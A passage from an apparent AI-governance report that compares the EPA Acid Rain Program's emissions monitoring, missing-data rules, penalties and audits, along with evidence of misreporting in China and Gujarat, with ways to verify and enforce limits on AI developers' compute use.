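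No realistic accuracy percentage would be enough to enforce a low ceiling on single runs. To keep hidden compute below 10^24 FLOP in a 30-day month, an auditor would have to account for all but 0.07 percent of this company's chip-hours. Even an accurate count of every job doesn't help if a developer splits one run into several. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring and propose a way for cloud providers to detect it.

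With a single threshold, a small excess can also carry a severe penalty. Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and a developer's meter, accurate to within 5 percent, shows 1.02 × 10^26. The run may or may not have broken the law, but the developer could lose the whole model. Under a cap with tradable permits, the developer would instead have to buy permits for the extra 2 percent.

A regulator could allow for measurement error by leaving a margin. If estimates can be off by 30 percent, a run is certain to be legal only when the estimate is below 0.77 × 10^26 FLOP, and certain to be illegal only when it is above 1.43 × 10^26. With a meter accurate to within 5 percent, those thresholds become 0.95 × 10^26 and 1.05 × 10^26. If the law set each developer's working ceiling at the lower threshold for its own meter, a developer that installed the more accurate meter could use almost a quarter more compute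 in a run.

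## Hours with no valid measurement

Even accurate monitors break down, but a limit on annual tons requires a complete record. If missing hours counted as zero, a broken monitor would save its owner money. The coal unit in the earlier example emits about 2.5 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour, so each day without a working monitor would save about 60 allowances, worth $18,000 at the 2004 price. Part 75 therefore requires a value for every hour in which a unit burns fuel, according to the eCFR, and EPA says this applies "without exception". For hours with no valid reading, owners report substitute values, which rise as the monitor's record gets worse.

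### The substitute values

A working monitor can also produce invalid readings. Readings don't count if the owner has missed the deadline for a required test or the monitor has failed one. Schakenbach and colleagues mention testing companies that made a mistake and told the plant about it only weeks later. If the monitor had in fact failed, the owner had to use substitute data.

An owner can fill a gap with a certified backup monitor or hire a crew to measure the smoke, but many plants have no backup and crews are expensive. Most plants therefore have their computers calculate a substitute value from the monitor's availability, which is the percentage of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours with valid data. Those hours cover one year for a unit that never shuts down. The values below are for sulfur dioxide concentration and come from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX,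 and flow rate*.

| Monitor availability | Short outage | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
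| 80 to 90 percent | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
| Below 80 percent | Maximum potential concentration, a fixed worst case for the unit's fuel | Same |

The steps for flow are similar, but the computer mostly uses past readings taken at about the same electrical output, because a unit at half power produces much less smoke.

If a unit runs all year, its monitor can be out for 438 hours (5% of 8,760), or about 18 days, before it drops below the top level. An outage stays in the calculation until the unit has run for another 8,760 hours, and it can make later outages more expensive.

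### What an outage costs

Suppose the example unit's sulfur dioxide monitor is out of service for 48 hours while the smoke contains a steady 500 parts per million. The unit emits about 120 tons in that time. One in ten of the monitor's last 720 valid readings was above 560, the highest was 750, and the unit's maximum potential concentration is 1,000.

If the monitor's availability is 98 percent, the owner reports 560 parts per million and surrenders about 14 extra allowances, worth $4,300. At 85 percent, the owner reports 750 and surrenders about 60 extra allowances, worth $18,000. At 78 percent, the owner reports 1,000 and surrenders twice as many allowances as the unit needed, at an extra cost of $36,000. For a six-hour outage, the owner with the best record would pay nothing extra, and the one with the worst would pay about $4,500.

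These costs add up quickly at a badly run plant. A unit that ran for 8,000 hours a year with a monitor that worked three-quarters of the time would have 2,000 missing hours. If those hours were counted at the maximum potential concentration, its owner would need about 5,000 extra allowances, worth $1.5 million.

The owner of a unit with a scrubber can lose more money in a single outage. If the scrubber removes 95 percent of the gas, the smoke contains 50 parts per million and the unit emits about 12 tons in 48 hours. But the owner can use the ordinary steps only if operating records show that the scrubber worked during the outage. Without those records, the owner has to report 1,000 parts per million, or about 239 tons, at an extra cost of $68,000. This applies even if the monitor had no earlier outages.

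Congress had put the same assumption into section 412 of the Clean Air Act, which treats a unit without satisfactory data as uncontrolled for the entire gap. EPA's steps are much more lenient for plants with good records, presumably because readings on either side of a short gap are good enough evidence of what happened during it. The maximum potential concentration is much closer to the law's assumption. An owner can't go without a monitor and pay for the high values, because section 412 also makes it illegal to run a unit that doesn't meet the monitoring requirements.

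### How often the monitors work

EPA (2021) reported that at the end of 2020, median availability was 99.8 percent for sulfur dioxide monitors and 99.9 percent for flow monitors. It also reported that every flow monitor was above 99 percent, but its analysis left out a small number of outliers.

EPA (2021) found that plants used substitute data for 0.9 percent of sulfur dioxide readings and 1.1 percent of flow readings from 2015 to 2019. Across all the gas and flow monitors it counted, plants used substitute data for 1.1 million of 181 million hours, and for 42 percent of those 1.1 million hours they used the group of methods most likely to overstate emissions. EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) reports that valid measurements still made up more than 99 percent of the hourly data in 2023.

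The typical monitor misses 0.1 or 0.2 percent of its hours, but the average for all monitors is about 1 percent, so a small number of plants probably account for most of the gaps. That would also explain why so many of the substitute values were the harshest ones.

Schakenbach and colleagues think the rising values gave owners a strong incentive to maintain their monitors. This is plausible, though nobody can measure the effect because all the plants faced the same rule. EPA chose the levels using data on how reliable such monitors had been, so ordinary equipment could meet them.

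### Who pays for a missing hour

Because of the substitute values, EPA doesn't have to find out why a monitor stopped. An owner who switches one off to hide a broken scrubber has no records showing that the scrubber worked, so must report worst-case emissions. Without this rule, the agency would have to prove that the owner had concealed emissions, and the owner would hold most of the evidence. The owner is also best placed to prevent gaps by keeping spare parts and scheduling tests on time.

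The disadvantage is that honest owners sometimes pay for tons their plants never emitted. The steps keep that cost low for rare, short outages.

The rule also relies on EPA knowing when a unit was running. A generator sends its electricity to the grid, so an owner can't easily claim that the unit was off during a missing hour. A compute regulator would need a reliable list of a company's chips to know how many chip-hours the company must account for. The rule wouldn't cover chips missing from the list.

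### An illustration: counting unlogged compute as restricted

A compute regulator could presume that every unlogged chip-hour went to restricted work and that the chip was in use for the whole hour. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence. The rule and the numbers here are only illustrative.

A company has a million H100-equivalents and a 20 percent ceiling on capabilities research. In a 14-day period, its chips provide 336 million chip-hours. The company logs 95 percent of them and can't account for the other 16.8 million. It logs 57.1 million chip-hours, or 17 percent of the total, as capabilities research.

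If the regulator ignored the gap, it would divide 57.1 million by the 319.2 million logged hours and get 17.9 percent. The company would appear to comply, although its true share could be as high as 22 percent. Under the presumption, the regulator adds the missing hours to the research hours and gets 73.9 million, or 22 percent, which puts the company 6.7 million chip-hours over the ceiling. The company must either show that at least that many of the missing hours went to something else or accept the penalty. If it can't improve its logs, it will have to keep logged capabilities research to 15 percent, a quarter less than the law allows.

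The company gains nothing by leaving a research job out of the log, because the job counts the same whether or not it is logged. The company could still gain by logging the job under a false label, so auditors would have to concentrate on the labels.

The presumption works best when the ceiling is measured in chip-hours. If the ceiling were in FLOP and the regulator assumed that the missing chips ran at peak speed, the 5 percent gap would count as almost 14 percent of the company's FLOP, because real jobs reach only about a third of peak speed. The company could then use only 7 percent of its chip-hours for logged capabilities research.

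The minimum shares suggested by the AI Futures Project include a presumption of this kind. An hour that a company can't document doesn't count toward its 70 percent minimum for customers or its 25 percent minimum for published safety research. A company that left 5 percent of its hours unlogged would need all the rest to meet the two minimums, so it would have none left for capabilities research.

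### Idle chips

The presumption could punish a company that obeyed the limit. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that has slowed down uses 20 percent of its compute for capabilities and leaves 7 percent idle. Idle chips have no jobs to log, so the regulator would count their hours as restricted and put the company's restricted use at 27 percent.

The company would need evidence that the chips were idle, much as the owner of a scrubber needs its operating records. Idleness is easy to show for new racks not yet connected to power. Chips out for repair should have repair records and use little electricity. It is harder for spare chips, because the company may keep them switched on, ready to replace broken ones. A monitor on each chip's electricity supply, like the one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, could check them, provided that the auditor controls the reference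 recording.

The rule also has to specify whether proven idle hours count toward the total. If they don't, the company's share rises from 20 to 21.5 percent, and it breaks a 20 percent ceiling because some of its chips failed. If they do, a company could buy cheap old chips, leave them switched off and do more research on its new ones. A regulator could prevent this by counting idle hours only up to a normal level, such as 7 percent.

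### Confidential customers

Larsen and Dean's log gives an auditor no transcripts for customers whose data the AI company has agreed not to keep. If a third of the customer traffic in their example were confidential, treating it as unlogged would raise the company's capabilities share from 20 to 37 percent. The company would have to turn those customers away or break its promise to them.

But the log still records that each job took place, so an auditor could match the entries with invoices, ask a sample of customers to confirm them, and then count the hours as customer service. The remaining risk is that a friendly customer is really doing the company's research. The AI Futures Project describes a version in which an outside firm uses the company's models to generate training data and sends it back. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on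 their customers' data. This would make the loophole less useful, and an auditor could check compliance from purchase and training records without reading private conversations.

### Broken logs

If the example company's logging system crashed for six hours, it would lose the records of 6 million chip-hours, or 1.8 percent of the fortnight's total. Under a strict presumption that all unrecorded work is capabilities research, the crash would use up 9 percent of the company's permitted capabilities research. A regulator could copy EPA's steps and let a company with a good record fill a short gap by assuming the same mix of work as just before and after it.

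But this would be riskier for compute. A power plant's smoke usually changes little in six hours, especially if the owner has to show that the scrubber was working. A data center can switch from answering customers to training a model and back in that time. At a third of full speed, a million H100s could do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in six hours, seven times the strictest proposed limit on a training run. A safer rule would give credit only for specific jobs supported by other evidence. For instance, customers' invoices could show that the chatbot kept working during the crash, and saved snapshots could show that a declared training run continued.

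EPA's top level would also be too lenient, because a company could leave 5 percent of its hours unlogged and still qualify. Stack monitors miss only about a fifth as many hours. No one yet knows how complete compute logs can be, so a regulator could collect several months of data before setting the levels, as EPA did with its data on monitor reliability.

### A government that rejects the presumption

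A legislature can impose the presumption within its own country, and courts can enforce it, but an international version would need each government's agreement. To rebut the presumption, a government would have to reveal what its chips had been doing, including any military work. Scientific advisers to the UN call compute contested because some countries already restrict exports of important hardware. A government subject to those restrictions may suspect that its rivals want the chip list for other reasons.

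The presumption would also produce false accusations under a strict treaty. If a country had a million H100s and 5 percent of their hours were unlogged, the unlogged hours could in theory hide a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours, even at a third of full speed. Almost any gap in the log would look like a violation. But if gaps were ignored, the other side couldn't tell whether the country was complying, and Harack notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on being able to tell.

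One compromise is to require an inspection within a fixed time after a gap, and to apply the presumption only if the government refuses the inspection. The government could also be allowed to switch off the chips it won't account for and let inspectors confirm this from their electricity use. It would lose the chips' computing power but wouldn't have to reveal what it had used them for. A government could still refuse both options, but the other side could then count the unexplained chips as restricted in its own planning and decide whether to stay in the agreement.

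## From measurements to penalties: reporting, public data and enforcement

Once a plant's computer has filled the gaps in its record, the owner has a sulfur dioxide tonnage for every hour the unit ran. EPA adds up the year's tonnage in one database and compares it with the owner's allowances, which are recorded in another. An owner with too few allowances owes a fine that Congress set in advance. Much of this system could handle compute records, but AI companies' records contain more secrets than power companies' do, and no court could collect a similar fine from a government.

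### From hourly records to a yearly bill

Owners file a quarterly report with EPA containing hourly emissions, heat input and electrical output, required test results, and running totals for the year. A unit that never stopped would report about 2,200 hours per quarter. Judging by EPA's 2026 calendar, owners have about 30 days after a quarter ends to file. A representative of the owner certifies electronically, under penalty of fine or imprisonment, that the information is "true, accurate, and complete" to the best of their knowledge.

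All owners must use the same electronic format. Schakenbach and colleagues contrast this with EPA's other air programs, in which plants sent paper reports in no standard form that took staff a lot of time to analyze. EPA also gives owners a program that checks a report before they file it. For the coal unit in the earlier example, the program can multiply 500 parts per million by 60 million cubic feet and the constant K, and flag the hour if the report shows 4,890 pounds instead of 4,980. Some errors can't be corrected this way. If the program finds that a crew performed a required test incorrectly, the owner can't use the measurements that depended on it and has to report substitute data for those hours.

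EPA runs the same checks on every report it receives, along with others that it doesn't share with owners. One of them flags units whose heat input doesn't match their electrical output, which helps the agency decide where to send inspectors. EPA soon tells the owner whether the report is acceptable, so an owner who learns of a mistake in May can correct it long before the yearly accounting.

According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report* (2005), owners at first sent their emissions data on floppy disks and nearly everything else on paper, and EPA wrote individual letters about errors. Moving most of this online took about a decade.

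The second database, the Allowance Tracking System, works like a bank's ledger. Every allowance sits in a numbered account, and anyone, including individuals, can open one. A buyer can use an allowance for compliance only after EPA records the transfer. In 1995 the rules gave the agency up to five days to do this, because the paperwork came by mail. By 1997 it was processing 89 percent of transactions within 24 hours, according to Resources, a magazine from the think tank Resources for the Future. In 2004 account holders entered 93 percent of private transfers online themselves. They made nearly 20,000 transfers that year, covering 15.3 million allowances. About half of those allowances went to companies unrelated to the seller.

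EPA only had to compare the two databases once a year. It didn't have to approve these sales or the owners' plans for cutting emissions. For 2004, owners had until March 1, 2005 to buy any allowances they still needed. EPA then froze the accounts and deducted one allowance for every ton emitted. Account holders had 17.1 million allowances available, EPA deducted about 10.3 million, and the remaining 6.9 million carried over to later years.

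### The automatic penalty

Congress told EPA to raise the fine of $2,000 per excess ton with inflation every year, and EPA set it at $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. Under the U.S. Code, the fine is "due and payable without demand". In practice, EPA sends the owner a letter, and the owner has 30 days to pay. The owner must also give up one allowance from the following year's supply for each excess ton.

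In 2004, four of the program's 3,391 units emitted 465 tons more than their allowances covered. The fine that year was $2,963 a ton, so their owners paid about $1.4 million. Schakenbach and colleagues calculate that the missing allowances would have cost $139,500 at $300 each. The price rose from about $215 to about $700 during 2004, but even at $700 the allowances would have cost $325,500. The owners probably made mistakes, since the fine was four to ten times the market price and millions of spare allowances were for sale.

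The surrender of next year's allowances prevents owners from paying the fine instead of covering their emissions. With a fine alone, an owner would stop buying allowances if their price rose above the fine, and total emissions would exceed the cap. The allowances for the 465 excess tons that the four units emitted in 2004 came out of the 2005 supply.

EPA doesn't have to show that an owner meant to break the law, or persuade a judge to set a suitable penalty. Schakenbach and colleagues argue that ordinary court cases would have delayed the yearly accounting and unsettled the market. An owner who disagrees must use EPA's own appeal process before going to court.

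The automatic fine covers only excess emissions, meaning sulfur dioxide emitted without allowances or nitrogen oxides above a unit's limit. For other violations, EPA could seek up to $32,500 a day in 2006, and each excess ton also counts as a separate violation. The city of Detroit agreed to pay $61,600 after EPA (2004) alleged that its Mistersky power station had failed to file a monitoring plan, test results and data reports completely and on time. Such cases were rare, and Schakenbach and colleagues count nine that involved monitoring in ten years.

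Overall compliance with the sulfur dioxide limits has been estimated at about 99 percent and attributed to the incentives in the rules. The large supply of banked allowances must also have helped, because an owner who was short could always buy more. If companies could not buy extra allowances under a compute limit, compliance would depend much more on the penalty.

### What public data did

EPA published each plant's emissions and every allowance transfer. Traders told the agency that this gave them a firm basis for their deals. Brokers' fees fell from as much as $5 a ton in the early years to about 50 cents, and the time a trade took fell from months to a week or two. Standard contracts probably explain most of these declines, but public data also spared American traders the kind of shock that European traders had in 2006.

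Outsiders could also use the data to criticize the program. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, used EPA's figures to report that sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants had risen from 10.19 million tons in 2002 to 10.59 million in 2003. Quick's comparison of stack monitors with fuel records also depended on public plant-by-plant figures.

Power companies could not keep their emissions secret. Section 114(c) of the Clean Air Act protects trade secrets but not emission data, according to a 1991 policy notice that EPA (2025) attaches to its requests for information. This did the companies little harm, because emission data reveal few trade secrets.

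The question was harder when EPA began collecting greenhouse gas data from other industries. Many factories calculate their emissions from figures such as the amount of raw material they use, and some claim that these inputs reveal company secrets, according to J. J. Keller (2025). EPA (2011) decided which of the other data were confidential but postponed its decision on the inputs. Compute reporting raises the same problem because a company's job log, like a factory's inputs, reveals far more than its total chip-hours, which are comparable to a plant's tonnage.

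### A common format for compute records

A regulator could copy the standard format and the free checking software almost directly. Larsen and Dean have listed the fields that a job log needs, and writing a program to check many of them would require no knowledge of AI research. For example, a job that ran on 8,000 chips for 12 hours used 96,000 chip-hours, so an entry of 69,000 must be wrong. The program could also check that no chip worked more than 24 hours in a day, that the log has an entry for any AI agent that started a job, and that the total is consistent with the register of chips.

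These checks would find careless errors and some clumsy lies, but a company could still file a false log that added up. The regulator would also need tests that it kept to itself, as EPA does. It might look for projects that companies had labeled as safety research but that used an unusual amount of compute or fed data into the next model.

Agreeing on the format would take work, because companies define jobs differently and use different chips. It would still be much easier than agreeing on what counts as capabilities research, and the EPA's floppy disks suggest that the first version doesn't have to be good. Regulators in several places could share one format. Schakenbach and colleagues suggest that if several agencies run a program, one could write the checking software and the others could agree to use it. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most advanced AI, according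 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But these laws mostly require documents, such as safety plans and incident reports, which software can't check by arithmetic.

Compute reports would have to be more frequent than the quarterly reports EPA requires. A million H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five weeks, so a quarterly report might arrive after a banned run was over. Larsen and Dean's fortnightly reports would be frequent enough for a ceiling on research. For a ban on large runs, the regulator would need at least a daily summary of the log.

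Most compute limits have no equivalent of the allowance register. A company under a ceiling on its research share has no allowances to buy or sell, so the regulator only needs to compare each report with the ceiling. Christoph's tradable permits would need a register, which could be much like EPA's.

### What the public could see

Publishing a full job log would expose unreleased models, research ideas and customer names. A public list of chips by building could help thieves, hackers and foreign militaries. The public could still see the totals, as in this possible division.

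| Record | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Total chip-hours and the share in each category | Everyone |
| Conversion ratios, method and estimated error | Everyone |
| Number of entries the auditor tested, and how many failed | Everyone |
| Descriptions of a random sample of projects | Everyone, after the auditor approves any deletions |
| List of chips by site and serial number | Regulator and auditor |
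| Job log, code and training data | Auditor, on the company's premises |
| Customers' names and invoices | Auditor |
| Customers' conversations | Auditor for a small sample; nobody where the company promised not to keep them |

Even with only the totals, competitors could guess that a company had started a large training run if its research share jumped from one fortnight to the next. A regulator could publish the figures three months late to protect the timing of most runs, but the public would then be unable to object to a violation while it was happening.

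California already has rules for dividing records this way. According to LexBlog, large developers may delete trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but must keep complete copies for at least five years. The California Legislature's bill also exempts reports of serious incidents and of risks from internal use from the state's public records law. California lawmakers have therefore given AI companies more privacy than Congress gave power plants. The five-year rule could work well for compute logs, because an auditor who became suspicious in 2028 could check the original entries from 2026.

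Military work is the hardest to fit into a reporting system. A company could report it as a single block of chip-hours, and an inspector with a security clearance could confirm that the block contained what the company claimed. Without the inspector, the company could easily hide capabilities research in the block. If it reported 15 percent of its compute as capabilities research and another 10 percent as classified, its true research share could be as high as 25 percent.

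Outsiders could do less with these totals than they did with EPA's data, because they would need the underlying entries to repeat Quick's study. Researchers could only compare each company's total with estimates of its chip purchases and electricity use, which would reveal a large omission from the total but not a false label.

### Penalties for false reports in current AI law

No law yet limits how much compute a company may use for research, but several punish false statements by AI developers.

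| Law | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Enforcement begins in January 2027 |

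The EU penalty is the only one that rises with the company's turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The fine could apply to a false estimate of training compute, since developers must notify the Commission when they expect to cross the 10^25 threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30 percent, so it would struggle to prove that a figure just below the threshold was false.

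California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A false figure for chip-hours would not clearly fall under either. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to put their compute reports in the framework, so that lying about compute would also mean lying about the framework. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, the California Assembly notes. An honest labeling mistake would therefore go unpunished, whereas EPA collects its fine regardless of the owner's intent.

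Both states cut their penalties before the laws took full effect. California's maximum was originally $10 million. New York's was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until an amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also changed the definition of a large developer from one based on training compute to one based on revenue above $500 million a year.

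These amounts are small compared with the value of the compute. In the earlier example, a company with a million H100-equivalents went 6.7 million chip-hours over its ceiling in two weeks. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the excess compute was worth $13.4 million. A company that hid it with one false statement in California would risk at most $1 million. EPA's fine in 2004 was about ten times the price of an allowance, and a fine in the same proportion here would be $134 million.

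A regulator could also copy the surrender of future allowances, which would lower the company's ceiling for the next fortnight from 67.2 million chip-hours to 60.5 million. For sulfur, this nearly repairs the damage, because a ton that a plant avoids in 2005 roughly offsets an extra ton it emitted in 2004. But a company that broke a compute ceiling would keep whatever it had discovered, and could use it to do more with its smaller allowance.

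Nothing can offset a banned training run after it is finished. The regulator would need the power to make the company delete the model or keep it locked away. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block a release. That would keep the model from customers, but the company might still use it internally to speed up its research.

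The same draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed either draft without its own rule against false reports, it could remove the only American penalties designed to punish them. One federal bill would go further than the states in another respect. It would require an independent assessment, whereas the EU generally relies on the manufacturer's own declaration, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

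### Enforcement between governments

EPA could make its fine automatic because American law made it enforceable. Every plant was on American territory, needed an operating permit and was subject to the same statute. An owner who refused to pay or to surrender the allowances committed a further violation, and EPA could go to court. In an agreement between governments, the party that breaks the limit may also run the courts.

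Acid rain from American plants also fell on Canada, and the two governments signed an Air Quality Agreement in 1991. The United States–Canada Air Quality Committee's *2004 Progress Report* (2004) was the seventh in a series, published every two years, on how each country was meeting its commitments. Each government enforced its own laws on its own plants, and Canadians could look up American emissions on EPA's website. This suited two friendly countries that both wanted cleaner air and had no military advantage to gain by cheating.

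A compute treaty could begin the same way, by requiring each government to adopt the common log format, a fixed fine and the same checking software for its own companies. This would deal with companies that deceive their governments, but not with governments that cheat or help companies cheat.

For that, the other side would need its own evidence. Harack thinks that what a government can learn without the other side's cooperation, for example from satellites and spies, is of limited use for checking computations. One proposal is a data center that both sides have inspected and trust. It could do some of the work of EPA's computers by running the agreed checks on both countries' logs and releasing only the results. Harack judges that governments could not verify rules about data center computing today, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Until then, governments would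 rarely have solid findings on which to base a treaty's penalties.

Governments could also copy the automatic part of EPA's penalty by agreeing on the consequences beforehand. Suppose a treaty limits two countries to 100 million chip-hours of research a month each, and one uses 110 million. The treaty could cut that country's limit to 90 million for the next month. If the country ignored the cut and kept using 110 million, the other could raise its own limit to 110 million without breaking the treaty. The threat would discourage a government that cared about keeping its lead, but if it failed, total research would rise from 200 million chip-hours to 220 million, whereas EPA's penalty pushed emissions back toward the cap.

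Withholding chips would limit a violator's compute. The governments that control exports from TSMC and ASML could cut off its supply. But this threat would be very unequal, because the United States has far more influence over those exports than China does. A country that expected to lose its supply would also have another reason to build its own chip factories.

Chips that stop working when their computing allowance runs out, as in Petrie's design, could enforce a limit without a court. If both governments had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Neither is likely to accept that for chips its military depends on.

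Whatever consequences a treaty lists, it would need a short deadline for settling disputes. EPA could wait until March to settle the previous year's accounts, but if governments took even two months to agree on whether a country had broken the limit, that country could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in the meantime if it had a million H100s.

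## Gaming the measurements and auditing them

Power companies measured their own emissions and hired the crews that tested their monitors. In the earlier example, a monitor that read 5 percent low would have saved its owner about $300,000 a year. Yet Schakenbach and colleagues count only nine enforcement cases over monitoring in ten years, in a program that grew to more than 3,000 units. Either few owners cheated or EPA caught few of those who did. AI companies would also keep their own records under a compute limit, and evidence from China and India suggests that such records can be badly wrong.

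### How EPA guarded against cheating

Some owners tested their monitors with in-house teams and others hired testing companies. Either way, the owner paid the testers, which gave them a reason to please the company they were checking.

Owners had to tell EPA and the state air agency when they planned to test a monitor, so that officials could watch. An observer can see whether the crew follows the approved method, which is hard to tell later from paperwork. But owners picked the date and could make sure the monitor was in its best condition that day.

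The person who signed a plant's report could be imprisoned for false statements, and also had to declare that they had personally examined the report and questioned the staff responsible for the data. This made it risky to sign without checking. But the declaration covered only what the signer knew and believed, so it gave little protection against staff who deceived their managers.

EPA inspected some of the plants whose reports its software had flagged. The inspectors examined equipment, read maintenance logs, watched tests and interviewed staff, and some brought their own instruments. EPA also chose some plants at random, so an owner with unremarkable data couldn't rule out a visit. Schakenbach and colleagues warn that inspectors who make surprise visits may find the unit shut down.

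The officials who ran the program think the vast majority of owners wanted to comply and that most problems came from misunderstanding the rules. EPA therefore put a lot of work into explaining them. It published a question-and-answer manual of about 380 pages and ruled on several petitions a month from owners in unusual situations. Owners who dealt with the agency regularly often reported possible violations that it would not otherwise have heard about. But the officials could count only the violations they knew of.

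### What the inspector general found in 2019

In *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019), the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, tested both the software and the inspections. Its staff recalculated about 234,000 results of daily, quarterly and yearly tests from a random sample of 77 units. Every pass or failure the owners had reported matched the underlying numbers.

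This is good evidence that owners weren't reporting passing results that their own data contradicted. It is weaker evidence that the data were true, because owners supplied both the results and the underlying readings, and anyone who invented readings would have invented ones that passed.

Only a visit can settle that, and visits were rare. From the start of 2016 to the end of June 2018, EPA and its contractor inspected the monitors at 16 plants, out of more than 1,000. At that rate the average plant could expect a visit about once every 150 years, although EPA focused on large emitters. It was spending about $60,000 a year on these inspections and expected the budget to fall.

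EPA relied on the states to do the rest, but nothing in Part 75 required them to. Of the ten states that the inspector general contacted, nine did no full inspections under the program, and the tenth, Michigan, had not done any recently. Most of the ten did at least some of the recommended checks when they visited plants for other reasons. New Hampshire did not count its visits as Part 75 audits, but it made equivalent checks at all six of its plants every year. States had once committed to full inspections at 10 percent of their plants as a condition of federal grants, but those commitments disappeared sometime between 2004 and 2010.

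The 16 inspections led to 50 recommendations, nearly all about problems that EPA could not have found without a visit. Most concerned out-of-date plans, missing entries in maintenance logs, or mistakes in using substitute data, which look more like carelessness than fraud. In 2009 the same office had reported a more basic problem, that EPA had no reasonable assurance that the gas cylinders used to calibrate the monitors matched their labels. The agency responded with a program to test the cylinders.

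The nine cases could reflect little cheating or little detection. Widespread under-reporting is unlikely, because monitor readings nearly matched coal records on average in Quick's comparison. But the gaps at individual plants were wide enough to hide moderate cheating at some of them. The best reason to believe the owners is that they had little need to cheat, because those who were short of allowances could buy more for a few hundred dollars a ton.

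### China: monitors and satellites disagree

Chinese power plants did not have that option. In 2007 China's environment ministry began requiring high-emitting plants to install continuous monitors, and from the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to publish hourly readings online. On July 1, 2014, the limit on the concentration of sulfur dioxide for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", the crowded and polluted areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

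Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces with sulfur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite. The monitor data ran from November 2013 to July 2016. Across all the plants, monitor readings fell 13.9 percent after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards.

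A satellite can't easily separate one plant from its neighbors. The comparison therefore used 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal generating capacity within 35 kilometers, and averaged the satellite readings over that area.

| Isolated plants | Fall in monitor readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.8 percent | 18.3 percent |
| Regions with the 200 limit | 32.5 percent | 20.8 percent |
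| Key regions with the 50 limit | 51 percent | About zero |

(The figures are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls. On an ordinary scale, the 51 percent is about 40 percent.)

The two columns aren't expected to match, since the satellite also picks up sulfur dioxide from factories and other nearby sources. In the regions with the looser limit, the satellite recorded a fall about 64 percent as large as the one the monitors recorded. At the same ratio, it would have recorded a fall of about 33 percent in the key regions, but it recorded almost no change. Karplus and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a false deadline set one year after the real one and found no comparable fall, so ordinary trends probably don't explain the result.

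The obvious interpretation is that some plants in the key regions reported cuts they had not made, but this isn't proven. The sample is small, and monitors in those regions still showed plants breaking the new limit in about half of all hours just after the deadline, which is odd if the owners were freely faking their data. But plants did have opportunities to cheat. An earlier review of the Chinese system found that local officials took too little part in the first tests of the monitors and lacked the capacity for thorough field inspections.

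The disagreement appeared where the limit was hardest to meet. A plant emitting 65 milligrams in a key region broke the law no matter how hard its owner had tried to comply, while an American owner in the same position could have bought allowances. Most proposed compute limits resemble the Chinese standard in that companies couldn't buy permits to exceed them. Companies may report accurately while disclosure is voluntary or a ceiling is loose, but a regulator therefore shouldn't assume they will keep doing so under a 15 percent ceiling that would make them lose their lead.

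### Gujarat: changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the problem lay with the auditors. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since a firm could lose its certification for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

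The prices suggested that many audits were fictitious. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $500, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the commonest type, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules:

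- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

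Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false passes fell by 80 percent. Six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was also 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

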